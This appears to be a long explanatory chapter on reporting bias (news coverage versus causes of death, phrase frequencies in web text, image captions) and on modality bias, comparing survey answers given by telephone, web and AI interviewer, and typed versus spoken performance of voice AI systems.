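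The CDC supplied the death counts, except for terrorism, which it does not count separately. The researchers searched for articles in Media Cloud, an open database of online news, using a list of keywords for each cause. Acisu (2025), in a methods note with the same title as the study, explains that an article counted only if it mentioned the cause more than once. This removed many obituaries, which name a cause of death without discussing it, and cut the *New York Times*'s cancer articles from 2,163 to 625.

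| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of *New York Times* articles | Coverage relative to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.1 times |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 times |
| Homicide | under 1% | just over 40% | 43 times |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | 18% | about 27,000 times |

(The shares are of the 15 causes only.)

The three outlets have different politics, but their coverage differed much less from one another's than from the death statistics. Fox News gave homicide a larger share of its coverage than the other two did, 52% according to *What do we die of?* (2025), a column in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*. When the researchers repeated the search on more than 200 American news sources, they found more coverage of cancer and Covid-19 and slightly less of terrorism, but otherwise much the same pattern.

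Our World in Data's own figure for terrorism is 18,240 times, not 27,000. The difference seems to come from rounding, since the code in its *Media Deaths Analysis* rounds every percentage to three decimal places, which turns terrorism's 0.00068% of deaths into 0.001%.

Neither number deserves much weight, because the deaths and the articles cover different things. The 16 deaths are those that terrorists caused in the United States. The articles, roughly 2,800 in the *New York Times* when calculated from the published shares, include those about terrorism anywhere, and 2023 was the year of Hamas's attack on Israel. The homicide search has a similar weakness. Its keywords include "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime", so an article about an attack that killed nobody could count.

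The finding about common diseases is more reliable. Even if half of the matches for homicide and terrorism were wrong, removing them would raise heart disease's share of *New York Times* articles only from 2.8% to about 4%, far below its 29% share of deaths.

An earlier comparison gave similar results. *Charting Deaths* describes how Owen Shen and fellow students at the University of California, San Diego, made it for a data science course, using data up to 2016 on American deaths, articles in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, and Google searches. Ritchie (2019) reports that heart disease caused about a third of the deaths they considered and got 2% to 3% of the coverage. Cancer caused slightly less than a third and got 13% to 14%. Suicide, homicide and terrorism together caused under 3% and got more than two-thirds. Cancer's share of coverage was about three times what the 2025 analysis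 found for 2023, but the two projects searched in different ways, so this doesn't show that newspapers came to cover cancer less.

Google searches matched the causes of death better than newspaper coverage did, mainly because 37% of the searches were about cancer. People evidently look up illnesses that they would not choose to read about in the news. Heart disease, however, had as small a share of searches as of articles.

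Isch's *Death in the news* examined 14 causes over a longer period, from 1999 to 2020. Major American publishers ran one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes in the number of deaths from a cause accounted for only about 2% of the changes in its coverage. The argument that a steady bias can still leave the trend visible, which worked fairly well for Facebook's vaccination survey, therefore fails here.

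### Whether the news should match the deaths

Many journalists would reply that people don't read newspapers for mortality statistics, and Our World in Data largely agrees. Its researchers write that a newspaper full of stories about heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same every day. Ritchie adds that articles can help to prevent deaths, so a well-covered danger might kill fewer people because of the coverage. A murder also raises questions that a heart attack usually doesn't, such as who did it and whether the police have caught the killer.

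This reply is sound as long as readers don't mistake how often stories appear for how often events happen. Researchers at Our World in Data think they often do. In a 2024 Pew survey, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely got any. But worried people may seek out crime news, and people in dangerous places have more of it to read. The researchers also point out that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen over the past year, although it fell a great deal over the period.

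Other evidence suggests that readers are harder to mislead. The belief that news coverage makes people overestimate dramatic risks rests largely on one 1978 study, which asked people to estimate annual deaths from about 40 causes. Becker (2024) reports that the psychologist Thorsten Pachur reanalysed its data along with two newer studies. News coverage was skewed toward dramatic causes, but in the newer studies people were no more likely to overestimate those causes than undramatic ones. Their estimates depended much more on how many people they knew who had died of each cause.

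Readers can therefore correct the newspapers from their own experience. A program that learns only from text can't, so the journalists' reply no longer holds when someone uses their articles as data on how often things happen, which the journalists never tried to record.

News reports are still a good way to find individual events that newspapers take care to cover, though a poor way to compare those events with ones that newspapers ignore. *Identifying civilians killed by police with distantly supervised entity-event extraction* (2017) concerns programs that search the news for people killed by American police. Brian Burghart and colleagues had already compiled one of the best lists of such deaths, and Burghart estimated that they had read two million headlines and opening paragraphs. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had meanwhile added media reports to police records and found twice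 as many deaths as earlier government analyses.

### Murder, breathing and blinking

In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 and showed that the same distortion extends far beyond the news.

| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 |
| "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "hugged" | 610,040 |
| "blinked" | 390,692 |
| "was late" | 368,922 |
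| "was on time" | 23,997 |

Similarly, phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" appeared 18 million times, while the equivalent phrases for the spleen appeared 47,000 times, though nearly everyone has both.

Their figures for crashes can be compared with official statistics. Americans had about 4.3 million car crashes in 2006, 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text contained about 7,300 mentions of plane crashes for every plane crash that year, compared with 2.7 mentions per motorcycle crash and 0.4 per car crash. The text also covers other years and countries, so the ratios are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

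Gordon and Van Durme explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention how many legs a man has if he has only one. Someone who says they bought a book doesn't add that they owned it afterward. People also dwell on what interests or matters to them, even when it isn't surprising, so a report of a forest fire will list the houses it destroyed and leave out the effect on chipmunks.

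How often a claim is repeated in text is therefore weak evidence of what is normal. Van Durme and colleagues had earlier tested this on Knext, a program that turned sentences into general claims such as "a person may have eyes". Human judges preferred claims that Knext had found at least twice to those it had found once, but finding a claim more than twice made no further difference.

The obvious facts do appear in text indirectly, and Gordon and Van Durme proposed looking for them in what sentences imply. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day.

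### The colour of a banana

A language model learns from the same lopsided text, so it might learn that bananas are green. "Green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana" in Google's scanned books, since writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. Paik and colleagues tested this in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) by asking people for the usual colours of 521 objects and comparing the answers with the text and with the models of the time.

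The models did little better than counting phrases. Choosing the colour that most often appears beside an object's name in the scanned books gives the right answer for 36% of the objects, and RoBERTa, one of the best models tested, got 38%. When asked to complete a sentence about the colour of most bananas, it ranked green first.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test a year later on much larger models. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, counting phrases gave the right colour 44% of the time. After seeing five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model got 82% and Google's PaLM got 81%. Smaller models in the same families did worse. As the models grew, their answers agreed more closely with people's judgements, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell.

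The larger models may have picked up the indirect clues that Gordon and Van Durme described. Liu and colleagues suggest the models may have learned what "most" implies, or remembered longer passages that state the colour outright. Their experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but it did show that a model need not reproduce the raw frequencies of its training text, which many researchers had doubted.

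Both studies are now dated, and recent tests have found a different weakness. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 language models everyday problems with an unstated requirement. For example, a car wash may be close enough to walk to, but the car has to get there too. Many models focused on details such as the numbers and missed the requirement, and they did worse on problems with more distracting numbers. Some identified the requirement and still gave the wrong answer. When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading framing, the models could often state the fact they had ignored. They had therefore learned it, even though people rarely write it down, but had failed to apply it.

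### What captions leave out

A photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not anybody mentions it, and Paik and colleagues found that training models on images as well as text reduced their errors about colour. But these models learn to connect pictures with words from captions, which people write, so reporting bias can still affect them.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for four things that captions tend to omit: how many objects there are, where they are in relation to each other, what is absent, and what happens before or after. Someone posting a photograph from a match writes that they are at the game, not that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues searched the captions for suitable keywords, then read samples of 100 to see how many of the matches really described the picture. (A search for "right of" also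 finds "right of way".)

| Information in the caption | LAION, captions from the web | Training data for the Molmo model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 16.8% |
| Position | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions.

They then asked models to choose the right caption for a picture or to count the objects in it. Openly available models scored 54 percentage points below people on average. These were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, so the gap is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The more lasting result is that larger models and larger sets of web captions helped little. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help much either, which suggests that the omissions aren't unique to English speakers.

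Increasing size did fix the colours, and Kamath and colleagues explain the difference convincingly. Black shoes and a black horse are nearly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. But the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam, so a model needs many more examples to learn "before", and captions contain few.

Images also fail to help when a model relies more on its expectations than on the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes tests with altered images, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models often counted wrongly, and adding the brand's name to the image lowered their accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. This is almost the reverse of the banana problem, in which older models had learned the exception from text and missed the rule. The models in these tests had learned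 the rule so thoroughly that they missed visible exceptions to it.

### Asking, counting and measuring

The most direct remedy is to ask people for what they would normally leave out. Kamath and colleagues compared captions that different projects had collected for the same photographs. Instructions that asked for more detail produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as the original instructions. Using their own instructions, they also got annotators to write about absence and time. Training on the new captions improved a model's performance. Because the photographs were the same, the difference must have come from the instructions, which is good evidence that caption writers' habits caused the original omissions.

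Paik and colleagues also compiled their list of colours by asking people. People rarely write unprompted that spinach is green, but they will say so in a survey. Asking works best for facts that somebody thinks to ask about, so it can fill known gaps more easily than unknown ones.

Official records avoid the problem in another way, by making entries compulsory. Every death in the United States gets a certificate with one main cause, however ordinary, so Our World in Data could measure how far news coverage departs from the recorded causes. Gordon and Van Durme made the same kind of comparison using crash statistics. But a record contains only the categories its designers chose. The CDC's database had no entry for terrorism, and it assigns a single underlying cause to a patient who may have had several diseases. Records can also be incomplete when the people who fill them in have reasons not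 to report something. This happened with the count of killings by police, and newspapers supplied the missing cases.

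## Modality bias in surveys: the same question by telephone, on screen and face to face

Survey respondents also leave things out, and how much depends partly on whether they are talking to a person or filling in a form. In the summer of 2014, Pew Research Center randomly assigned Americans to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or on the web. On the telephone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. Because the assignment was random, it is unlikely that one group had much happier families than the other.

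### How a channel changes an answer

People surveyed by telephone tend to give the interviewer answers that make them look better, so they overstate how much they give to charity and understate how much they drink. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. People may also soften an opinion that could make the conversation awkward, such as contempt for a politician the interviewer might support.

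Telephone respondents also hear the possible answers instead of seeing them, so with five options they have to remember the first while listening to the fifth. The last option is the easiest to remember, so people choose it too often. This is called a recency effect. On paper or a screen, people in a hurry tend to settle for the first option that seems good enough.

Suppose that opinion is evenly split between options A and B, and that a tenth of respondents choose without thinking. If an interviewer reads out A and then B, those people pick B, the last option they heard, and A gets 45%. If a web form lists A first, they pick A, and it gets 55%. The results differ by 10 points even though embarrassment affected no one's answer. Reversing the order for a random half of respondents brings both figures back to 50%, but the careless answers remain in the data. If 80% of people really preferred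 A, the survey would still give 77%.

People can reread text but have to remember speech, so spoken questions put more strain on memory, as Spiegelman and Conrad (2025) explain in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*. They asked 1,014 people online how much time they spent on activities such as watching television, and gave most of them a definition of each activity. The definition of television, for example, excluded streamed programmes. Answers fitted the intended meaning best when people got a short, conversational recording and a few bullet points on the screen. The questions were always in writing, so the experiment compared ways of explaining a question and did not test whether interviews and written forms produce different answers.

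The channel also affects how long people take to answer. Someone on the telephone may hurry to avoid keeping the interviewer waiting, while someone filling in a web form alone can take longer to think or rush through unnoticed.

### Why researchers assign the channel at random

In an invented town, everyone answers a council survey about loneliness honestly. Half prefer to answer by telephone, and 26% of them are lonely. The other half prefer the web, and 14% of them are lonely, so the true figure for the town is 20%. If the council lets people choose, the telephone result will be 12 points higher than the web result, entirely because different people use each channel.

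Now suppose that half of the lonely people won't admit it to an interviewer. The telephone figure falls to 13%, and the two channels seem to agree. If the council had instead assigned people to a channel at random, the telephone would have given 10% and the web 20%, and the 10-point difference would have been the effect of the interviewer.

### Pew's 60 questions

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) describes an experiment of this kind. The participants belonged to a standing panel that Pew had recruited from a national telephone survey. They all used the internet and normally answered Pew's surveys on the web. Pew assigned half to a telephone interviewer and half to the web. 1,494 people answered by telephone and 1,509 on the web, and Pew weighted each group to match the population.

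| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Talk to neighbours at least a few times a week | 58% | 47% |
| Could not always afford the food the family needed in the past year | 20% | 28% |
| Very unfavourable opinion of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |

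The gap averaged 5.5 percentage points across the 60 questions, with a median of 5 and a range from 0 to 18. Eight questions had gaps of 10 points or more.

Pew's average gap makes the effect of the channel look a little larger than it is. Pew counted every gap as positive, whichever way it went, so chance alone would have produced an average gap of one or two points between groups of this size. For each question, Pew also compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the largest gap, whichever differed more. But chance can't explain gaps of 14 or 18 points.

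Most of the largest gaps fit the idea that people try to please or impress an interviewer. Of the 21 questions with gaps of at least 7 points, 16 concerned politicians, personal matters such as health and money, discrimination against minorities, talking to neighbours or going to religious services. Questions on plain facts, such as whether people had a passport or had read a newspaper the day before, showed little or no difference. But people also rated their happiness the same way in both channels and said equally often that they had done voluntary work, which the theory doesn't predict.

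Pew found less evidence of trouble with memory or the order of options, perhaps because it had designed most of the questions for the telephone and its panel members were used to surveys. In one possible case, Pew asked people how often they had seen a doctor in the past year, then how they had arrived at the number. On the telephone, 15% chose "based on a general impression", compared with 7% on the web. It was the last of four options, so people on the telephone may have picked it because they had just heard it, or they may really have been guessing to save time.

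Some differences between the web and telephone results came from the questionnaire. The web form offered "Never heard of/Not sure" as an answer about politicians, but telephone interviewers accepted it only if people volunteered it. On the web, 40% gave no rating of the senator Harry Reid, compared with 31% by telephone. Offering this option made no difference for famous figures such as Clinton.

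### When the channel changes a comparison

Because people are embarrassed by different things, the survey mode can change some groups' answers more than others'. Among Republicans, 36% told an interviewer that they had a very unfavourable opinion of Clinton, compared with 53% on the web. Democrats' unfavourable ratings of her hardly differed between the two modes.

The way a survey is conducted can hide a real difference between groups or exaggerate one. By telephone, 21% of white people and 23% of others said that they had gone without seeing a doctor in the past year because of the cost. On the web, the figures were 22% and 40%. A researcher with only the telephone interviews would have concluded that the two groups had nearly equal access to a doctor.

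When Pew asked whether Black people face a lot of discrimination, white respondents were more likely to say yes by telephone than on the web (50% against 37%), while Black respondents were less likely to (71% against 86%). The racial gap was therefore 21 points by telephone and 49 on the web. Only about 130 Black people answered by telephone and 90 on the web, so the true difference between their telephone and web answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points. Still, the pattern makes sense if both groups were trying not to offend an interviewer.

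### What random assignment could not fix

Random assignment makes groups comparable only until people start to drop out, as in the Anturane trial. About 64% of panel members took part in both the web and telephone groups, but the two sets of respondents differed. Those who had answered all of Pew's earlier surveys were more likely to take part on the web (97%) than by telephone (83%), while those who had missed at least one were more likely to take part by telephone (44%) than on the web (32%).

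Differences in who answered on the web and by telephone particularly distorted the results on internet use. On the web, 36% said they used the internet "constantly", compared with 28% by telephone. Pew already knew from an earlier survey how often its panel members used social networks, and 40% of those who answered on the web were heavy users, compared with 30% of those who answered by telephone. When Pew compared people with similar habits, the gap shrank from 8 points to 5, so roughly 3 points came from who answered and 5 from how they answered. Pew could separate the two effects only because it had information on its members from before the experiment. Adjusting for people's earlier participation made little difference to its results on other subjects.

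### Finding out which answer is true

Pew could not tell which group was more truthful about their families or finances. Researchers who study drug use and sexual behaviour often assume that the survey method that draws more admissions is more accurate, because people have more reason to hide such behaviour than to invent it.

One of the best-known experiments of this kind appeared in *Science* in 1998. Turner, Ku and colleagues (not the Turner of the antidepressant studies) surveyed 1,690 American boys and young men aged 15 to 19. About a fifth filled in a paper questionnaire. The rest heard the same questions through headphones and answered by pressing keys on a computer. In the computer group 5.5% reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5% on paper, according to Portner (1998), in *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior*. The computer group also reported more crack cocaine use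 in the past year (6% compared with 3.3%) and more gun carrying in the past month (12% compared with 8%).

The 1.5% represents only about five boys, so the ratio between the two figures is very uncertain, anywhere from 1.5 to 9 by a rough calculation. But the difference is too large for chance to explain.

Neither group had to tell an interviewer their answers, so this experiment doesn't measure the embarrassment of speaking to one. Laura Lindberg, one of the researchers, suggested that boys thought other people were less likely to read an answer in a computer than one on paper. The headphones may also have helped boys who read badly. But poor reading should have affected ordinary questions too, and the two groups gave very similar answers on less sensitive subjects, so privacy is the better explanation.

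Checking answers against an outside record is better than assuming that more admissions mean more accurate answers. Turner, Ku and colleagues cite an estimate that women's answers in face-to-face interviews accounted for only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States. That figure shows how many abortions went unreported, but not which women failed to report them.

In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a human telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and asked about good and bad points in their academic careers. They checked each person's answers against university records. The records also covered graduates who hadn't answered, so the researchers could separate false answers from differences in who took part. People admitted more and answered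 more accurately on the web than to an interviewer, with the automated system in between. According to Pew Research Center's summary of the study, graduates who had failed a class were more likely to deny it to an interviewer than on the web.

This is good evidence for the usual assumption, although an old exam failure is much less sensitive than illegal drug use, and recent graduates find forms easier than most people do. Privacy can have drawbacks in other populations. *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics* (2017) reports a trial with 340 participants in rural South Africa that compared answering an interviewer with entering answers on a computer. Participants reported more socially undesirable sexual behaviour when they entered the answers themselves, but they also skipped more questions and took longer.

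### Telephone against face to face

Researchers in poorer countries often have to choose between interviewing people in person and by telephone. Castaing, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality*, compared the two methods in rural Nigeria. They gave mobile phones to 937 households, so that lack of a phone excluded nobody, and asked them identical questions by telephone and in person. The two interviews were about six days apart, and a randomly chosen half of the households had the telephone interview first.

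Castaing and colleagues examined 20 measures, and telephone answers typically differed from those in person by 17% or 18% in relative terms. For example, the share of people who said they had recently been ill or injured was 7 percentage points higher by telephone, a relative difference of 18%. People were more likely to say "yes" and to agree with statements over the telephone, and they gave rounder numbers. Castaing and colleagues think telephone respondents were paying less attention. As with Pew's web respondents, people were also gloomier about their current lives when the interviewer was further away. But they were more optimistic about the future, which embarrassment doesn't explain.

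Castaing and colleagues also compared each person's telephone and in-person answers. For illness, 23% of people reported it only by telephone and 16% only in person, so 39% gave different answers, although the overall rates differed by only 7 points. Mismatches were more common when questions had more options, occurring in 36% of answers to yes-or-no questions and 82% of answers on a ten-step scale.

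People can answer the same question differently twice, even through the same channel. Nobody had two interviews through the same channel, so the experiment can't show how many of the mismatches came from changing the channel. Some of the rise in mismatches also comes from longer scales having more possible answers. People who answered at random would disagree with themselves half the time on a yes-or-no question and nine times out of ten on a ten-step scale. The average differences don't have this problem, because random inconsistency would not push one channel's answers consistently higher.

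Leaving out households without phones also distorted about half of the measures, but usually by less than interviewing by telephone did and in the opposite direction. Such errors can partly cancel, as in the town with back pain, so giving those households phones could make a telephone survey less accurate.

In *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, Baseler and Chen (2026) randomly assigned small-business owners in Uganda to a telephone or in-person interview, with either a new interviewer or one they had met before. Baseler and Chen found few effects on averages, the spread of answers or dropout, but some differences in socially desirable answers. Business owners who take part in repeated surveys may be better at answering them than Nigerian farming households. In Nigeria, people with more schooling gave more consistent answers. The questions also differed, so a gap measured in one country is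 a poor guide to the gap in another.

### Reading and hearing about new technology

The channel can affect even opinions that people have no reason to hide. In *Language modality influences risk perception* (2023), Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues ran three experiments with 984 people in total. Participants read or heard the same information about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, then judged how risky and beneficial the technologies were. Those who heard the information were more favourable overall.

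One possible reason is that people rely more on intuition when they hear a problem and reason more analytically when they read it, as Geipel and Keysar (2022) found in five experiments. Listeners may therefore judge a technology by their general impression of it, while readers weigh the points against each other.

Researchers could use university records to check whether a graduate had failed a class, but they have no such record of the right opinion about a new technology. Reading may allow more careful thought, but a spoken question may better predict people's reactions to a product they will mostly hear about from friends or a voice assistant. Leeds University Business School's *Alexa, does listening to you change my risk perception?* advises survey designers to consider the effect when they ask about unfamiliar subjects. A poll that reads out a description of a new technology and one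 that prints it could find different levels of public support, even if both are conducted honestly.

### AI interviewers

An AI telephone interviewer speaks like a person, but there is no human interviewer on the line. Older systems played recorded questions and took answers by keypad or simple speech recognition, and many people gave up on them. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* (Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues, 2023) found that automated calls in Pakistan had a completion rate 91% lower than calls by human interviewers. Modern systems use a language model, so they can handle interruptions, requests to pause and vague answers.

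Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested an AI telephone interviewer on 104 members of an American panel who normally took surveys by telephone. Seventy picked up and 30 finished. Another 29 hung up during the introduction, which told them they were speaking to an AI. A human interviewer later surveyed 24 people about the experience, and most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the group was small and excluded those who had hung up during the introduction.

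The trial also revealed a type of error that doesn't happen on a form. When people who were asked to choose between "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" said only "liberal", the first version of the system recorded "somewhat liberal". Leybzon and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that built the system, changed it so that it asks again, but it can still mishear people.

Lang and Eskenazi (2025), in *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI*, tested a similar system in Peru, mostly on university students. Of the 2,539 people it called directly, 131 (5.2%) completed the survey. Lang and Eskenazi judged that the AI came close to human interviewers in the quality of answers to structured questions, but was worse at getting people to elaborate. They compared its results with what the company's interviewers usually collect, and did not randomly assign people to an AI or a human.

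The main question, whether people tell an AI things they wouldn't tell a person, is still largely open. *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) set out two conflicting expectations. One theory held that people respond socially to a computer with human features, which should bring back the embarrassment of answering a person. But survey research suggested that people stayed candid with a computer even when it had a voice. Computer voices are now much more lifelike, so results from 2001 may no longer hold.

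*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compares an AI that speaks with one that types. Participants rated the two about equally, but their typed answers were shorter and denser than their spoken ones. The researchers had planned to test whether people gave more authentic opinions in typed chats, using participants' own ratings of how accurate their answers were, but they left that analysis to others. Koca describes a planned experiment that would test modality more directly by randomly assigning 800 people to a human or AI caller and comparing their answers about confidence in vaccines. Without records to check against, the experiment could show that the answers differ but not which are true.

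### Moving online and mixing channels

American pollsters mostly used the telephone for decades. Pew Research Center now does most of its US polling online, which makes today's answers harder to compare with old ones. If Pew had asked people how satisfied they were with family life by telephone one year and online the next, the share of very satisfied people would have appeared to fall by 18 points.

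A pollster can ask the question both ways in the same year and use the gap between the answers to adjust the old figures. This works if the gap stays the same, but the gap in Clinton's ratings came almost entirely from Republicans, so it would shrink if the number of Republicans fell. The adjustment is safer for factual questions, where the gap is often near zero.

Using two channels in the same survey creates a similar problem. If half of the sample answers by telephone and half on the web, the share very satisfied with family life is 53%. If the telephone share later falls to a fifth, the figure drops to about 48% although nobody's satisfaction has changed. Keeping the mixture constant avoids this. From 1984 the British Labour Force Survey interviewed people in person the first time and by telephone afterwards, according to *To mix or not to mix data collection modes in surveys*. Comparisons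 between successive quarters can then still be sound, but a change in one person's answers between the first and second interviews may be due to the switch to telephone.

Pollsters mix channels because each one misses some people. Mixing improves the estimate only if the error from missing those people is larger than the error from answers that change with the channel. In the town with the lonely residents, 20% are lonely, but a web survey reaches only the people who prefer the web and gives 14%. Adding the telephone for everyone else gives 18.7% if one lonely person in ten conceals it from the interviewer. If half conceal it, the mixture gives 13.5%, slightly worse than the web alone. The two approaches are equally accurate when about 46% conceal it.

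Nobody knows that percentage in a real survey, but a pollster can estimate it by assigning some people to a channel at random. Glazerman, in 2025 slides on another Ugandan experiment, recommends this for surveys in which in-person interviews cost about three times as much as telephone ones. The recommended approach is to call people first, try the other channel for those missed, and keep a random group for in-person interviews as a check. The check is most useful when it covers the groups the researchers want to compare, since the results from Pew's two channels differed most in the gaps between groups.

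A single interview can also mix channels. An interviewer can visit people at home, persuade them to take part and ask the ordinary questions, then hand over a computer for the embarrassing ones. Everyone then answers each question through the same channel, so a difference between two groups can't come from one having used the telephone and the other the web. The South African trial suggests that researchers should expect more unanswered questions.

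## Modality bias in AI data: the same request typed and spoken

People answer some questions differently on the telephone than on a form, partly to avoid embarrassing themselves in front of an interviewer. A language model doesn't have that motive, but it too may answer a typed question correctly and the same question wrongly when it is spoken.

### Two ways to handle speech

In the older kind of voice assistant, called a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads it out. The language model receives the recogniser's text, including any errors, but nothing about how the person said the words. *Text Takes Over* gives the example of "Great job", which can be praise or a taunt depending on the tone.

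In the newer kind of voice system, one model takes in the sound directly, so tone and hesitation can reach it. But the model must work out the words and their meaning together, and it doesn't necessarily use the tone. Liberman (2026), in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, discusses "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen", a paper that tested four such systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.

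### The same questions in both forms

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, built a test, VERA, by taking 2,931 questions from five written tests. The questions covered competition maths, web research, graduate science, memory for long documents and plain facts. A language model reworded them for listening, so that "2024" became "twenty twenty-four", and a speech synthesiser read them out.

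| System | Question | Maths | Average of the five tests | Seconds before the reply starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | typed | 74.8% | 51.7% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | typed | 10.4% | 16.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-realtime | spoken | 6.1% | 11.3% | 2.7 |
| Cascade using GPT-5 | spoken | 59.1% | 27.0% | 10.5 |

Lin and colleagues stress that GPT-5, working in text, scored nearly 69 points higher in maths than GPT-realtime did by voice. Both models are made by OpenAI, but GPT-5 reasons at length before it replies and GPT-realtime doesn't. GPT-4o, an older model that also replies quickly, solved only 12 of the 115 maths problems in writing, and GPT-realtime solved 7 by voice. So about 64 of the 69 points are the gap between two typed models, and only about 4 are the gap between a typed model and a spoken one. This split is rough, because GPT-4o isn't an exact text counterpart of GPT-realtime.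 Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of modality, because the systems differ in many other ways.

They also screened about 22,000 questions down to 2,931, dropping those that needed a diagram or gave a listener too much to remember. Typed and spoken versions went through the same screening, so the comparison is fair, but the gap might be wider for questions less suited to speech.

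*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 10,220 multiple-choice questions, each in six versions that present the clue and the possible answers as different combinations of text, pictures and sound. A clue might be the words "dog barking" or a recording of a dog. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right picture for 79.8% of the written clues and 58.9% of the recorded ones, while people scored about 92% on both. Without any clue, the score was 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so the answer choices alone don't reveal the answer. The 21-point gap therefore reflects a weakness in the model. But the recordings include music and street noise as well as speech, so the gap doesn't measure only the difference between typed and spoken requests.

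### How far the gap had closed by 2026

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. A program played the customer, and a task counted as completed if the company's database ended up correct. In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before replying, completed 54%. The voice systems completed 31% to 51% when the caller had an American accent and there was no background noise. With noise, other accents and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%.

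The best voice system was only 3 points behind GPT-4.1 in good conditions, but 34 behind GPT-5. As in VERA, most of the gap is between models that reason before answering and models that answer immediately.

Ray and colleagues also had people review 43 failed calls from tasks that text models could do but most voice systems could not, even on a clear line. The voice systems' most common fault was bad reasoning, in 13 calls, followed by transcription errors, in 10. The simulated customer caused the failure in nine. Many calls stalled at the start because the system got a name or email address wrong, even after the caller had spelled it out.

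*IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice systems recover from interruptions, gave models the same conversations as recordings and as transcripts. Six versions of Gemini scored about the same on both, with gaps of at most 2 points. Nine set-ups of models that anyone can download scored about 8 points higher on transcripts. For Google's models, at least, listening instead of reading no longer lowered scores much on this sort of task.

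Other scores for 2026 models are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced a set of difficult written questions that the firm had turned into speech. GPT-Realtime-2 got 96.6% on it, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. When the leading systems make so few mistakes, the test can't show much about any remaining gap between typed and spoken requests. Paired typed and spoken scores are hard to find for the newest systems, such as Gemini 4 Live and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.

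### Sound, training data or time

The sound itself accounts for part of the loss in some downloadable models. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) traced most of the gap in two of them, Qwen and Phi-4, to one type of puzzle, in which several people say whether others are lying. Phi-4 solved 91.6% of these puzzles in writing but did no better than chance on the spoken versions. Without these puzzles, Phi-4's overall gap fell from 13.1 points to 3.9, and Qwen did slightly better with speech than with text. When the models were told to list the people in the puzzle before solving it, scores on the spoken version rose by 24 points for Phi-4 and 16 for Qwen. The names must therefore have been recoverable from the recording, but the models had been losing track of who said what.

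Having to speak can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gave two models identical spoken questions and changed only the form of the reply. Their written answers were substantially less accurate when they had to produce speech at the same time.

For the leading commercial systems, the largest cause is probably how little time they have before replying. Conversation works best if the reply starts within about half a second. GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds at its lowest effort setting and 2.33 seconds at the high setting, where it reasons best. Gemini 4 Live starts after 0.39 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

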